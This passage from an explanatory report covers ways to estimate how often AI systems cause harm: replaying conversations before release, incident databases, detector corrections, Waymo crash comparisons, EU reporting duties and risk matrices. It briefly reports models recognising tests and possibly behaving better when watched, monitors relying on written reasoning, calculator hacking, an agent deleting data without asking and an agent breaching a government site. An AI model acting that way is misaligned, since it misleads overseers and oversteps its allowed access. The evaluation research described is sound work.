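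Developers can check for this kind of error before releasing a new model by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model itself and comparing the simulated rate with the real one. GPT-5.2's rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000 in simulation and 56.0 in reality. Scaling up the forecast for GPT-5.4 in the same proportion would have raised it from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. But for help with non-violent crime, the same method would have lowered the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, when the actual rate was 11.4. The bias evidently varied between models, so a correction based on the old model is only rough.

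The age of the conversations matters too. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during those weeks, which may explain part of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods and concluded that the most recent ones might have been better.

### Searching for new kinds of failure

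Forecasting a rate is only possible for a behaviour that somebody has thought of. When the researchers audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1, they found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have learned of it this way before the real release. It was the only significant new form of misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from the whole period. One retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour is little evidence of how many others an audit would miss.

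An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new behaviours. The researchers calculated that they would probably have noticed any that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. This calculation relies on an untested assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

### Whether a model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. If a model behaves well only during tests, its forecast failure rate would be lower than its actual rate with real users. Replayed conversations should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than prompts written for a test do, because real people wrote the messages.

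Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of simulated ones and 99% to 100% of traditional tests. The traditional tests were usually recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

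A model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about being tested as it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. Mentions of being in a test of its behaviour appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 27% of a set of tests for scheming. Reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model was also much rarer in real and simulated conversations than in those tests.

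The simulated conversations aroused slightly less suspicion than the real ones on all three measures. A commenter on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributed this to tool errors and other surprises in real conversations, such as a file that changes unexpectedly, which can raise a model's suspicion that it is being tested. If so, a simulation in which everything works smoothly may miss misbehaviour that such surprises provoke.

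### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying is harder for an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a file editor or a web connection. One task can involve hundreds of actions, and each depends on the state of files and services at the time. The developer also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could see what happened in the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past tool responses. It could also read from network services but not change them.

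The team measured realism by showing a judge model a real run and a simulated one and asking it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the team had refined the simulator over eight rounds, partly using this judge's results, so another judge might tell the two apart more easily.

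### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in April, forecast that about 56 in 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy before any other safeguards acted on them. The card calls the process "still experimental" and warns of "sometimes significant biases". It also reports a replay of coding tasks, in which GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4, mostly in minor ways.

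OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 replayed coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. If the flags are independent, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

There are two other possible explanations for Astra's improvement, though. Astra may have behaved better because it suspected a test. It mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks, which is much less reassuring than the result for GPT-5.2. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The monitor also relied on the models' written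 reasoning, and Astra's is less likely to contain incriminating information, according to the same card, so the monitor may have missed some of its misbehaviour.

OpenAI considers a different figure more informative about evaluation awareness, because several models had produced the original tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, compared Astra's simulated runs with the originals and mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. That figure measures how realistic the runs looked to the judge, but not what Astra suspected.

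A report published on release day can't include the outcome of its forecasts, and forecasts are much harder to trust without a later check against real use. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in September, but none of the changes it logged added that comparison. For GPT-5.4, anyone can compare the forecasts with the measured rates, and this comparison exposed the 21-fold error.

### Public conversations for outside evaluators

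Only the developer has its users' private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked for a substitute that outsiders could use. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT models.

WildChat gave less accurate predictions than recent private data, but better ones than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. Across three GPT-5 releases, Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own data. Predictions from WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying its conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate.

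Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, which makes some dishonesty harder to recognise. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for dishonest behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

The public data are least useful for predicting how agents behave. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with agents than for the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight dishonest behaviours, including those six, so the two figures probably measure error differently. Either way, an outside evaluator should not rely on WildChat to forecast how a coding agent will behave.

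Outsiders can also use public data to compare developers, which no company could do with its private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misbehaviour. For the 11 models that also appeared in an earlier ranking based on invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.4 could have favoured OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same ranking with a second judge, but that was also an OpenAI model, so the result doesn't rule out this bias.

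### What the chatbot's makers could learn

Suppose the makers of the health-advice chatbot want to replace its model, and they replay a random 200,000 of last month's 2 million conversations. About 10,000 of these will concern doses. If 1 in 5,000 of those gets a dangerous answer, the makers should expect to see two, with a 14% chance of seeing none. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The chatbot's dangerous answers, at 1 in 100,000 of all conversations, are only just above that limit.

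The makers would do better to replay all 100,000 conversations about doses. They should then expect about 20 dangerous answers, compared with 0.6 from the 3,000 questions in their earlier test. Even so, if the new version gave 10 dangerous answers and the old one 20, that would be modest evidence of an improvement, because two equally safe versions would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

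If the forecast of 20 were off by OpenAI's median error, a factor of 1.5, the true number would be about 13 or 30 dangerous answers a month. If the later steps of the chain stayed the same, those would lead to 0.27 or 0.6 injuries. If the forecast were too low by a factor of 21, as with calculator hacking, there would be 420 dangerous answers and 8.4 injuries. The makers can't assume that their errors would resemble OpenAI's, so they would need to compare a few of their own forecasts with outcomes before relying on the method.

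Stopping after one reply is a particular problem for this product. A careful new version might ask for a child's weight before recommending anything. The grader would count that reply as safe, but the next one could recommend a dangerous dose. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several replies, but they were not studying medical advice. The software that removes personal details could also delete a patient's age, and the new version would then answer a different question.

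OpenAI's study also excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, temporary chats and users who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. With the same exclusions, a sample of a health chatbot's conversations would miss photographs of medicine labels, and probably many of the questions that people find most embarrassing. It would also miss uses that only the new version makes possible. If the new version could read medical scans, for instance, last month's conversations would contain no requests to read one.

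Estimating the risk of rare disasters requires other methods. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million, and an intruder who exploited the chatbot's security gap would not appear in last month's conversations. OpenAI therefore describes the method as a complement to adversarial testing, not a replacement.

Even a perfect replay would predict only how many bad replies the chatbot will give. The person who asked the original question never sees the new answer, so nobody can find out whether they would have followed it. A replay therefore measures only the first of the three uncertain steps that lead to harm, and the chatbot's makers can observe the other two only after release.

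## Measuring likelihood after deployment

Once the public is using the health-advice chatbot, its makers can look for injuries instead of predicting them. To estimate the likelihood of injury, they have to count the injuries, measure how much people used the chatbot, correct for injuries they missed, and compare the result with what would have happened without the chatbot. Public records of AI harm mostly provide only a count of harms.

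### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Its editors number each event, and had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software that searches the news to compile a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It contained about 18,935 events that month.

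Part of the difference arises because the OECD includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. Its November entries included a forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years.

A single entry can also cover harm to one person or to thousands. Prosecutors in Taiwan say a romance scam using voice-changing software defrauded more than 20,000 people, and the AI Incident Database lists it as one incident. A graduation ceremony in Arizona where a name-reading system skipped some graduates is also listed as one incident.

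The database gained 148 new entries from May to July 2026, 37% more than the 108 that an earlier roundup by Atherton reported for the three months to January. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against reading such figures as the frequency of harm, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. After noticing manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton went back through the local press, and at least 15 of the 148 entries concern that small country. Others describe much older events, such as an arrest in Maryland in 2021.

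Incident reports still help a risk assessor by showing that a kind of harm has happened at least once, and often how. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes work in which a researcher used language models to infer possible causes from such reports and arrange them in a fault tree. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) use incident records to rank types of harm by severity, without estimating likelihood. They note that the AI Incident Database's curators often rate the same incident differently, so severity is uncertain too.

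### Counts without exposure

A count of reported incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use the system, and how often a given amount of use does harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that one must separate these three factors before inferring a trend in risk from the count. If a chatbot's traffic doubled and journalists became twice as likely to report an injury, reported injuries would quadruple with no change in the risk per conversation.

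Self-driving cars provide a rare test of how well media reports track events, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and their yearly mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with the media reports in the AI Incident Database month by month. The correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late reporting raised it only to 0.20. From 2019 onward, the database had no incidents in about half of the months, although California had at least one collision report every month.

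Adjusting for mileage also changed the apparent trend. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database's monthly count of incidents was roughly flat, but the number per million miles fell. The fall was not statistically significant, so there may have been no improvement, but a flat count could hide one when mileage is rising.

The OECD says that incidents have received more media attention lately but make up a falling share of all AI news. That share doesn't measure likelihood, because it divides by the number of news events instead of the amount of use. If journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices, the share would fall even if AI systems were no safer. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how researchers use language models to put the AI Incident Database's reports into standard categories. This helps people follow a topic, but calculating a rate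 would still require data on the amount of use.

Mengesha and colleagues first ask how many harmful events happen per year among a given set of people or conversations. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, using direct measurements if possible and otherwise partial sources or expert judgement. If the highest plausible value for either is more than 100 times the lowest, they decline to answer. They could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, where attackers don't disclose their attempts and nobody reports the ones that fail.

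### Correcting an automatic detector

Unlike outsiders, the chatbot's makers know exactly how many conversations take place, and they can run a detector, such as a second language model, over all of them. Suppose the detector catches 80% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones, and the true rate is 1 dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations.

Of the month's 2 million conversations, 20 contain a dangerous answer, and the detector flags 16 of them. It also flags 2,000 safe conversations. The makers see 2,016 flags, or about 1 in 1,000 conversations, which is 100 times the true rate. They can correct for this with the formula

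true rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (share caught − false-flag rate).

Here it gives (0.001008 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001) = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, as it should.

The correction works only if the makers know the false-flag rate almost exactly. If they believed it was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, their estimate would be 0.000135, or 1 in 7,400, which is more than 13 times too high. At 0.11%, the estimate would be negative. Measuring the false-flag rate precisely enough is impractical, because getting its standard error down to half the size of the signal would take about 62 million conversations known to be safe, or 31 months of traffic.

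Running the detector only on conversations about doses helps much more than measuring for longer, because it removes most false flags and no dangerous answers.

| | All conversations | Conversations about doses |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a month | 2 million | 100,000 |
| Dangerous answers | 20 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 16 | 16 |
| False flags | 2,000 | 100 |
| Corrected rate, if the makers assume 0.09% false flags | 13.5 times the true rate | 1.6 times the true rate |

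A pharmacist could also read all 116 flagged conversations about doses in a few days. The makers would then have 16 confirmed dangerous answers and could divide by 0.8, the share of dangerous answers the detector catches, to get an estimated total of 20. This doesn't require the false-flag rate, but they would still need to estimate the share caught. They can do so by planting known dangerous answers among the conversations, although the planted ones may be easier to spot than real ones.

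### Injuries that nobody reports

A chatbot's maker has records of its dangerous answers but not of any injuries they cause. Someone who takes too much of a medicine on a chatbot's advice may never connect the illness with that advice, and a doctor who treats them may not ask where the dose came from.

If the makers hear about 5% of the 4.8 injuries expected each year, they can expect 0.24 reports a year. The chance of a year without any report is then e^(−0.24), or 79%. If they heard about every injury, that chance would be under 1%. A year without reports is therefore almost no evidence that this product is safe, though it would be strong evidence if reporting were complete.

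Dividing the number of reports by 5% gives the right answer on average, but a single year's reports can't produce an estimate near 4.8 injuries. A year with no reports gives an estimate of zero, and a year with one report gives an estimate of 20. The makers could instead apply the zero-failure bound from testing, which would give an upper limit of 60 injuries after a year without reports.

The 5% figure is a guess unless someone checks it against another source. Suppose that in a year, 24 people take a dangerous dose on the chatbot's advice without checking it. Six of them complain to the makers, poison centres record eight, and two people are in both groups. The complaints then include a quarter of the poison centres' cases. If they also include a quarter of all cases, the total is 6 / 0.25 = 24.

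This method assumes that appearing in one list doesn't make a person more likely to appear in the other. But frightened people may both complain and ring a poison centre. If four people were in both lists instead of two, the estimate would be 12, half the true number. Both lists would also miss people who never realised that anything was wrong.

A more direct method is to contact people after the chatbot gives them a dangerous answer. It gives about 240 of these a year, and the detector finds 192 of them. If the makers warned those users and asked what they had done, the replies would show how many took the dose and how many became ill. No test before release can measure either step. The warnings would also prevent some injuries, so the makers would have to record whether each person had taken the dose before being warned. People who took a wrong dose might be more or less willing to reply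 than those who did not.

### Updating an estimate month by month

The makers can combine their earlier estimate with the new reports by using a gamma distribution to describe what they believe about the monthly injury rate. This distribution has two parameters, a shape *a* and a rate *b*, and its mean is *a/b*. When injuries happen independently at a steady rate, *a* behaves like a number of injuries already seen and *b* like the number of months it took to see them.

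Suppose the makers start with a shape of 1 and a mean of 0.4 injuries a month. Then *b* is 2.5, so their earlier evidence counts for as much as seeing one injury in two and a half months. This is a weak belief, with a 90% range from 0.02 to 1.2. After a further *t* months with *k* reports, when a share *r* of injuries gets reported, the new mean is

(1 + k) / (2.5 + r × t).

Six months then pass without a report. If all injuries are reported, the mean falls to 1/8.5, or 0.12 a month. If only 5% are, the six months provide as much information as 0.3 months of complete observation, and the mean falls to 1/2.8, or 0.36 a month.

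| | Every injury reported | 5% reported |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After six months with no report | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| After six months with one report | 0.24 | 0.71 |

If every injury is reported, a single report in six months lowers the estimate, because the makers expected more than one. If only 5% of injuries are reported, the same report nearly doubles the estimate. A company that hasn't estimated the reporting rate, *r*, can't tell whether a report should raise or lower its estimate.

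The estimate also depends on the makers' starting belief. If they had been more confident, with a shape of 10 and the same mean, six months with no injuries and complete reporting would have lowered their estimate only to 0.32. The fall to 0.12 would be misleading, because the chatbot's true rate in this example is 0.4 and six months without an injury would happen by luck about 9% of the time.

### How far driverless cars have to go

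Driverless cars have the best exposure data of any AI product, since a mile is a clear unit and cars record their own distance. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The death rate for American drivers was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound, showing with 95% confidence that the rate for driverless cars is no higher would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

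By June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. That mileage doesn't complete RAND's test. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant one. The total combines many versions of the software. Waymo's crash comparison also covers only surface streets, while the national death rate includes freeways.

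The evidence is clearer for more common events. The table compares Waymo's crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, with Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

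The last row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right. Results from smaller samples are less reliable. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance. A company exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

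### The human side of the comparison

Most of the difficulty is in estimating the human crash rate used as the benchmark. Waymo must report even minor contact, but human drivers often don't call the police. The US road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is a national average and may not fit these cities, but Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human rate even without it. Waymo doesn't correct the human rate for serious crashes, so any that go unreported would make its advantage look too small.

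A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed cars. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo records how often its own cars are in crashes, so it has to count crashed cars for human drivers too. The national figure is 3.3 crashed cars per million miles, compared with 1.9 crashes. Using the smaller figure would make a driverless fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

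In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at an institute funded by American car insurers, independently compared automated vehicles with human drivers. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They thought 22% of the crashes certainly or possibly would have been reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

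The two studies use very different injury crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of streets, because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo's adjustment is sensible, since a busy centre has more crashes than a suburb, but a choice that changes the baseline severalfold deserves as much scrutiny as the crash count. Both studies found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 90% fewer on Waymo's own figures and 76% fewer on the independent ones.

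Both baselines include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so they show the effect of replacing average driving with Waymo, not whether Waymo drives as well as a careful person. A comparison with people in newer cars is stricter. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. Better cars therefore explain little of the gap, but it remains unclear how Waymo compares with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records their mileage separately.

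Nearly half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' driverless crashes were empty, so they had nobody inside to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimated the effect of this by comparing the share of reasonably serious crashes in which someone was hurt. That share was 66% for human drivers, 28% for all driverless cars and 44% for driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. They can't account for the whole difference in safety, because Waymo also has far fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys, and airbags deploy in empty cars too.

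Jang also found that towing is a poor measure of crash severity. In federal crash reports, which also cover automated cars with a human supervisor, tow trucks removed only the automated car in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159. Companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Few operators other than Waymo publish their mileage, so Jang could compare the types of crashes across companies but not the crash rates. Teoh and colleagues warn that their own results may not hold for other companies or for cities that Waymo has yet to enter.

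### What randomisation adds

Waymo and its critics have to adjust for differences in streets, cars and drivers because nobody assigned the journeys at random. A randomised trial balances these differences and any others that researchers haven't thought of.

In a randomized Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) compared radiologists supported by AI with the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. If hospitals had chosen whether to adopt the AI, a difference like this could have arisen because those using it had younger patients or better radiologists.

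Finding more cancers doesn't prove that harm has fallen, since some would never have made a woman ill. Cancers that appear between screenings better indicate what screening missed. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. These cancers are rarer than those found at screening, and even a trial of this size could not show whether AI reduced them.

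The chatbot's makers face the same problem. They could randomly give half their users a version that tells people to check every dose with a pharmacist. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of injuries, they would need to expect about 46 injuries among the other half. At 0.2 injuries a month in that half, the trial would take 19 years, even if they found every injury. If they measured dangerous answers instead, they could detect a halving in under five months, but they would have to assume that injuries fall in proportion.

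### Signs of harm and harm caused

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million that December, so the same share would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. This measures distress among ChatGPT's users. It doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, and talking to it may have made some of them safer.

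Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots respond badly. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of bad responses rose by a factor of 1.7, but fell from 60% to 33% as a share of these conversations. With rough allowances for error, their simulation gave a 59% chance that wider use came with a falling rate of harm and a 10% chance that the rate was rising. The remaining 32% was too unclear to classify.

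These estimates are weaker than they look because they rely on OpenAI's published results for difficult conversations. The team multiplied the number of conversations by the rate of bad responses in those results and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way, so the estimated improvement is OpenAI's own test result applied to the whole market. If ordinary conversations are easier to handle, the estimate of 4 million is too high. The estimates also count bad responses rather than injuries, though a bad response is closer to an injury than a user's distress is.

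An estimate based on news reports would have been much lower. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD's monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The true number of injuries could be far higher than three and far lower than 4 million.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, with higher rates for personal subjects such as relationships. They say "potential" because a conversation seldom shows what the person went on to believe or do. A language model sorted the conversations, and at rates this low, the result could change considerably if the model wrongly flagged even a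 small share of them.

Measuring the harm an AI system caused requires finding out what happened to its users and what would have happened without it. Suppose the health chatbot has 500,000 regular users, and 1 in 1,000 is injured by a wrong dose each year for any reason. About 500 users would then be injured each year without the chatbot's involvement, compared with 4.8 because of its advice. A hospital that blamed the chatbot whenever an injured patient had used it would overcount the injuries it caused by a factor of about a hundred. A conversation recommending the dose the patient took is much better evidence, but some of these patients would have found the same wrong figure elsewhere.

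### Duties to monitor and report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to routinely collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use (Article 72) and to report serious incidents to national authorities (Article 73). Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers generally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, or 10 if someone has died. Neither duty will apply before the postponed dates for high-risk systems, December 2027 and August 2028.

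Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European AI Office. A company that builds a health chatbot on someone else's model would usually not be that model's provider, so a report of an injury might reach the AI Office only if the model's provider heard about it.

Mengesha and colleagues object that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. They also point out that the reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them. Neither Article 72 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies how providers should analyse the data they collect. A provider could therefore comply without dividing its number of incidents by the amount of use.

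Mandatory reports may be more useful for finding causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases depend on what people choose to disclose, while developers can examine complete records of their own systems. A draft of the code would have had companies explain an incident's root cause and the chain of events behind it, including the outputs that contributed. If the chatbot caused an injury, the explanation could show whether the model recalled the wrong dose or confused pounds with kilograms.

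American state laws are narrower. California's law covers only a few developers of the most advanced models, and only events such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. New York has a similar law that takes effect in 2027. Neither law requires the reports to be public, and neither would cover one person's overdose. Australia's prime minister announced a new regulator in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached a government health website. The regulator would require rapid incident reports.

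Legal reporting thresholds also affect the data. In June 2025, the US road safety agency raised the amount of damage at which companies must report a driverless car crash. The number of reports could then fall even if driving did not improve, so anyone comparing the years before and after has to apply the same threshold to both.

### When an old rate no longer applies

A harm rate measured last year describes the product, its users and its uses as they were then. Waymo pools data from its software versions because separate figures for each would be too uncertain, and it uses other tests to decide whether a new version is ready. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service's overall record, but a rate calculated over 271 million miles could hide a dangerous fault in the latest version.

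A safety record from some cities may also not hold in a new one. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a recently added city with its own road layouts. This is good evidence that the advantage carried over to Atlanta, but Waymo could collect it only by driving there.

After a small update, the chatbot's makers can keep their old data but give it less weight. Suppose they found every injury over a year, and there were five. Starting from their gamma distribution, they would estimate 0.41 injuries a month, with a 90% range from 0.18 to 0.73. If they then update the model and count each old month as a fifth of a month, the estimate stays at 0.41, but the range widens to 0.07 to 0.97. They have to judge how much the update changed to choose that fraction, and for a completely new model they might give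 the old data no weight.

The chatbot's makers can often keep some of the old evidence unchanged. A new model may change how often the chatbot gives dangerous answers, but not how a human body reacts to a given overdose. The makers could measure how often the new version gives dangerous answers over a few months, then combine that rate with what they already know about the later steps. But if the new version sounds more confident, more people may act on its answers without checking, and the makers would have to measure that step again too.

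New users can make an injury rate inaccurate even if the software stays the same. Suppose 80,000 of the monthly conversations about doses concern adults and 20,000 concern children, and each group has 0.2 injuries a month. If the conversations about children double to 40,000, the old average rate predicts 0.48 injuries a month, but the actual number is 0.6, because a conversation about a child is four times as risky. Keeping separate rates for the two groups would let the makers predict this increase.

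A new use may have no earlier rate to go by. If the chatbot starts reading photographs of medicine labels, its record with typed questions shows little about how often it will misread a smudged decimal point. The makers would have to test the feature as a new product before release and keep a separate count of its conversations from the first day.

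## Combining the evidence and deciding

When the makers of the health-advice chatbot decide whether to release a new version, they may have a chain of estimated probabilities, a clean test, a replay of past conversations and a year of injury reports. They can use each piece of evidence for the step in the chain it bears on. The test and the replay show how often the chatbot gives a dangerous answer, follow-up calls to users show how many people act on one, and poison centres' records show how many of those people come to harm. The makers can't simply average the evidence, because a rate of dangerous answers and a count of injuries measure different things.

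Suppose the test and the replay leave the estimated rate of dangerous answers at 1 in 5,000 but narrow its uncertainty from a factor of 3 to 1.5. If the errors in the three steps are independent, the uncertainty in the number of injuries falls from a factor of 6.7 to 5. The best estimate is still 0.4 injuries a month, with a 90% range from 0.08 to 2.0. The makers then have to report the estimate and its range to whoever will make the decision.

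### Five ways to report the same risk

| Form | The chatbot's dosing errors |
|---|---|
| Word | "Low" |
| Score | 3 out of 9 |
| Matrix | Over 50% a year, fewer than 10 people injured: "medium" |
| Order-of-magnitude band | 0.1 to 1 injury a month |
| Distribution | Best estimate 0.4 injuries a month, 90% range 0.08 to 2.0 |

A word such as "unlikely" is quick to read, but readers will interpret it differently unless the writer defines it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a probability of up to 10%, which most people would consider too high a chance of a plane crashing to get on board.

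The score in the table comes from ranking likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplying the ranks. As with Canada's impact scores, doubling the score doesn't mean doubling the risk, even though a number looks more exact than a word. A matrix shows the two ranks separately, so readers can at least see whether a risk is frequent or severe. In this matrix, scores of 1 or 2 are low, 3 or 4 are medium, and 6 or 9 are high.

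| Chance in a year | Fewer than 10 injured | 10 to 100 injured | More than 100 injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| 10% to 50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose the chatbot has two more faults. One has a 12% chance of injuring 12 people in the coming year, which is 1.4 expected injuries. The other has a 9% chance of injuring 90 people, or 8.1 expected injuries. The matrix rates the first fault medium and the second low, so a maker who followed it would start with the fault that does less than a fifth of the expected harm. The error arises because the two faults fall just either side of the 10% line, while the matrix treats 12 injuries and 90 injuries as the same.

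A single cell can also cover very different risks. The security gap that could injure 1,000 people is rated medium whether the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 a year or 1 in a million, but the expected number of injuries a year is 10 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

Finer divisions help. Wisakanto and colleagues combine their order-of-magnitude bands in a matrix with ten risk levels. If both likelihood and severity have such bands, the expected harm within one cell can vary by a factor of 100. A risk one band higher on either scale may therefore not have a larger expected harm, but a risk two bands higher always does. A matrix like this is good enough for picking out which of a hundred risks need a closer look.

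A distribution takes the most work to produce, usually by Monte Carlo simulation, but it's the only one of the five forms that gives the chance of exceeding a limit. An assessor can also reduce a distribution to a band or a word later, but can't recover it from a word such as "low".

Companies can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. The final version, published in July 2025, requires them to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They can express the result as a score, matrix, probability distribution or other adequate format, and a word such as "moderate" is enough. This flexibility is understandable for risks that nobody can yet quantify well, but it lets two companies comply with estimates that a regulator can't compare.

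### Safety cases and the arithmetic of confidence

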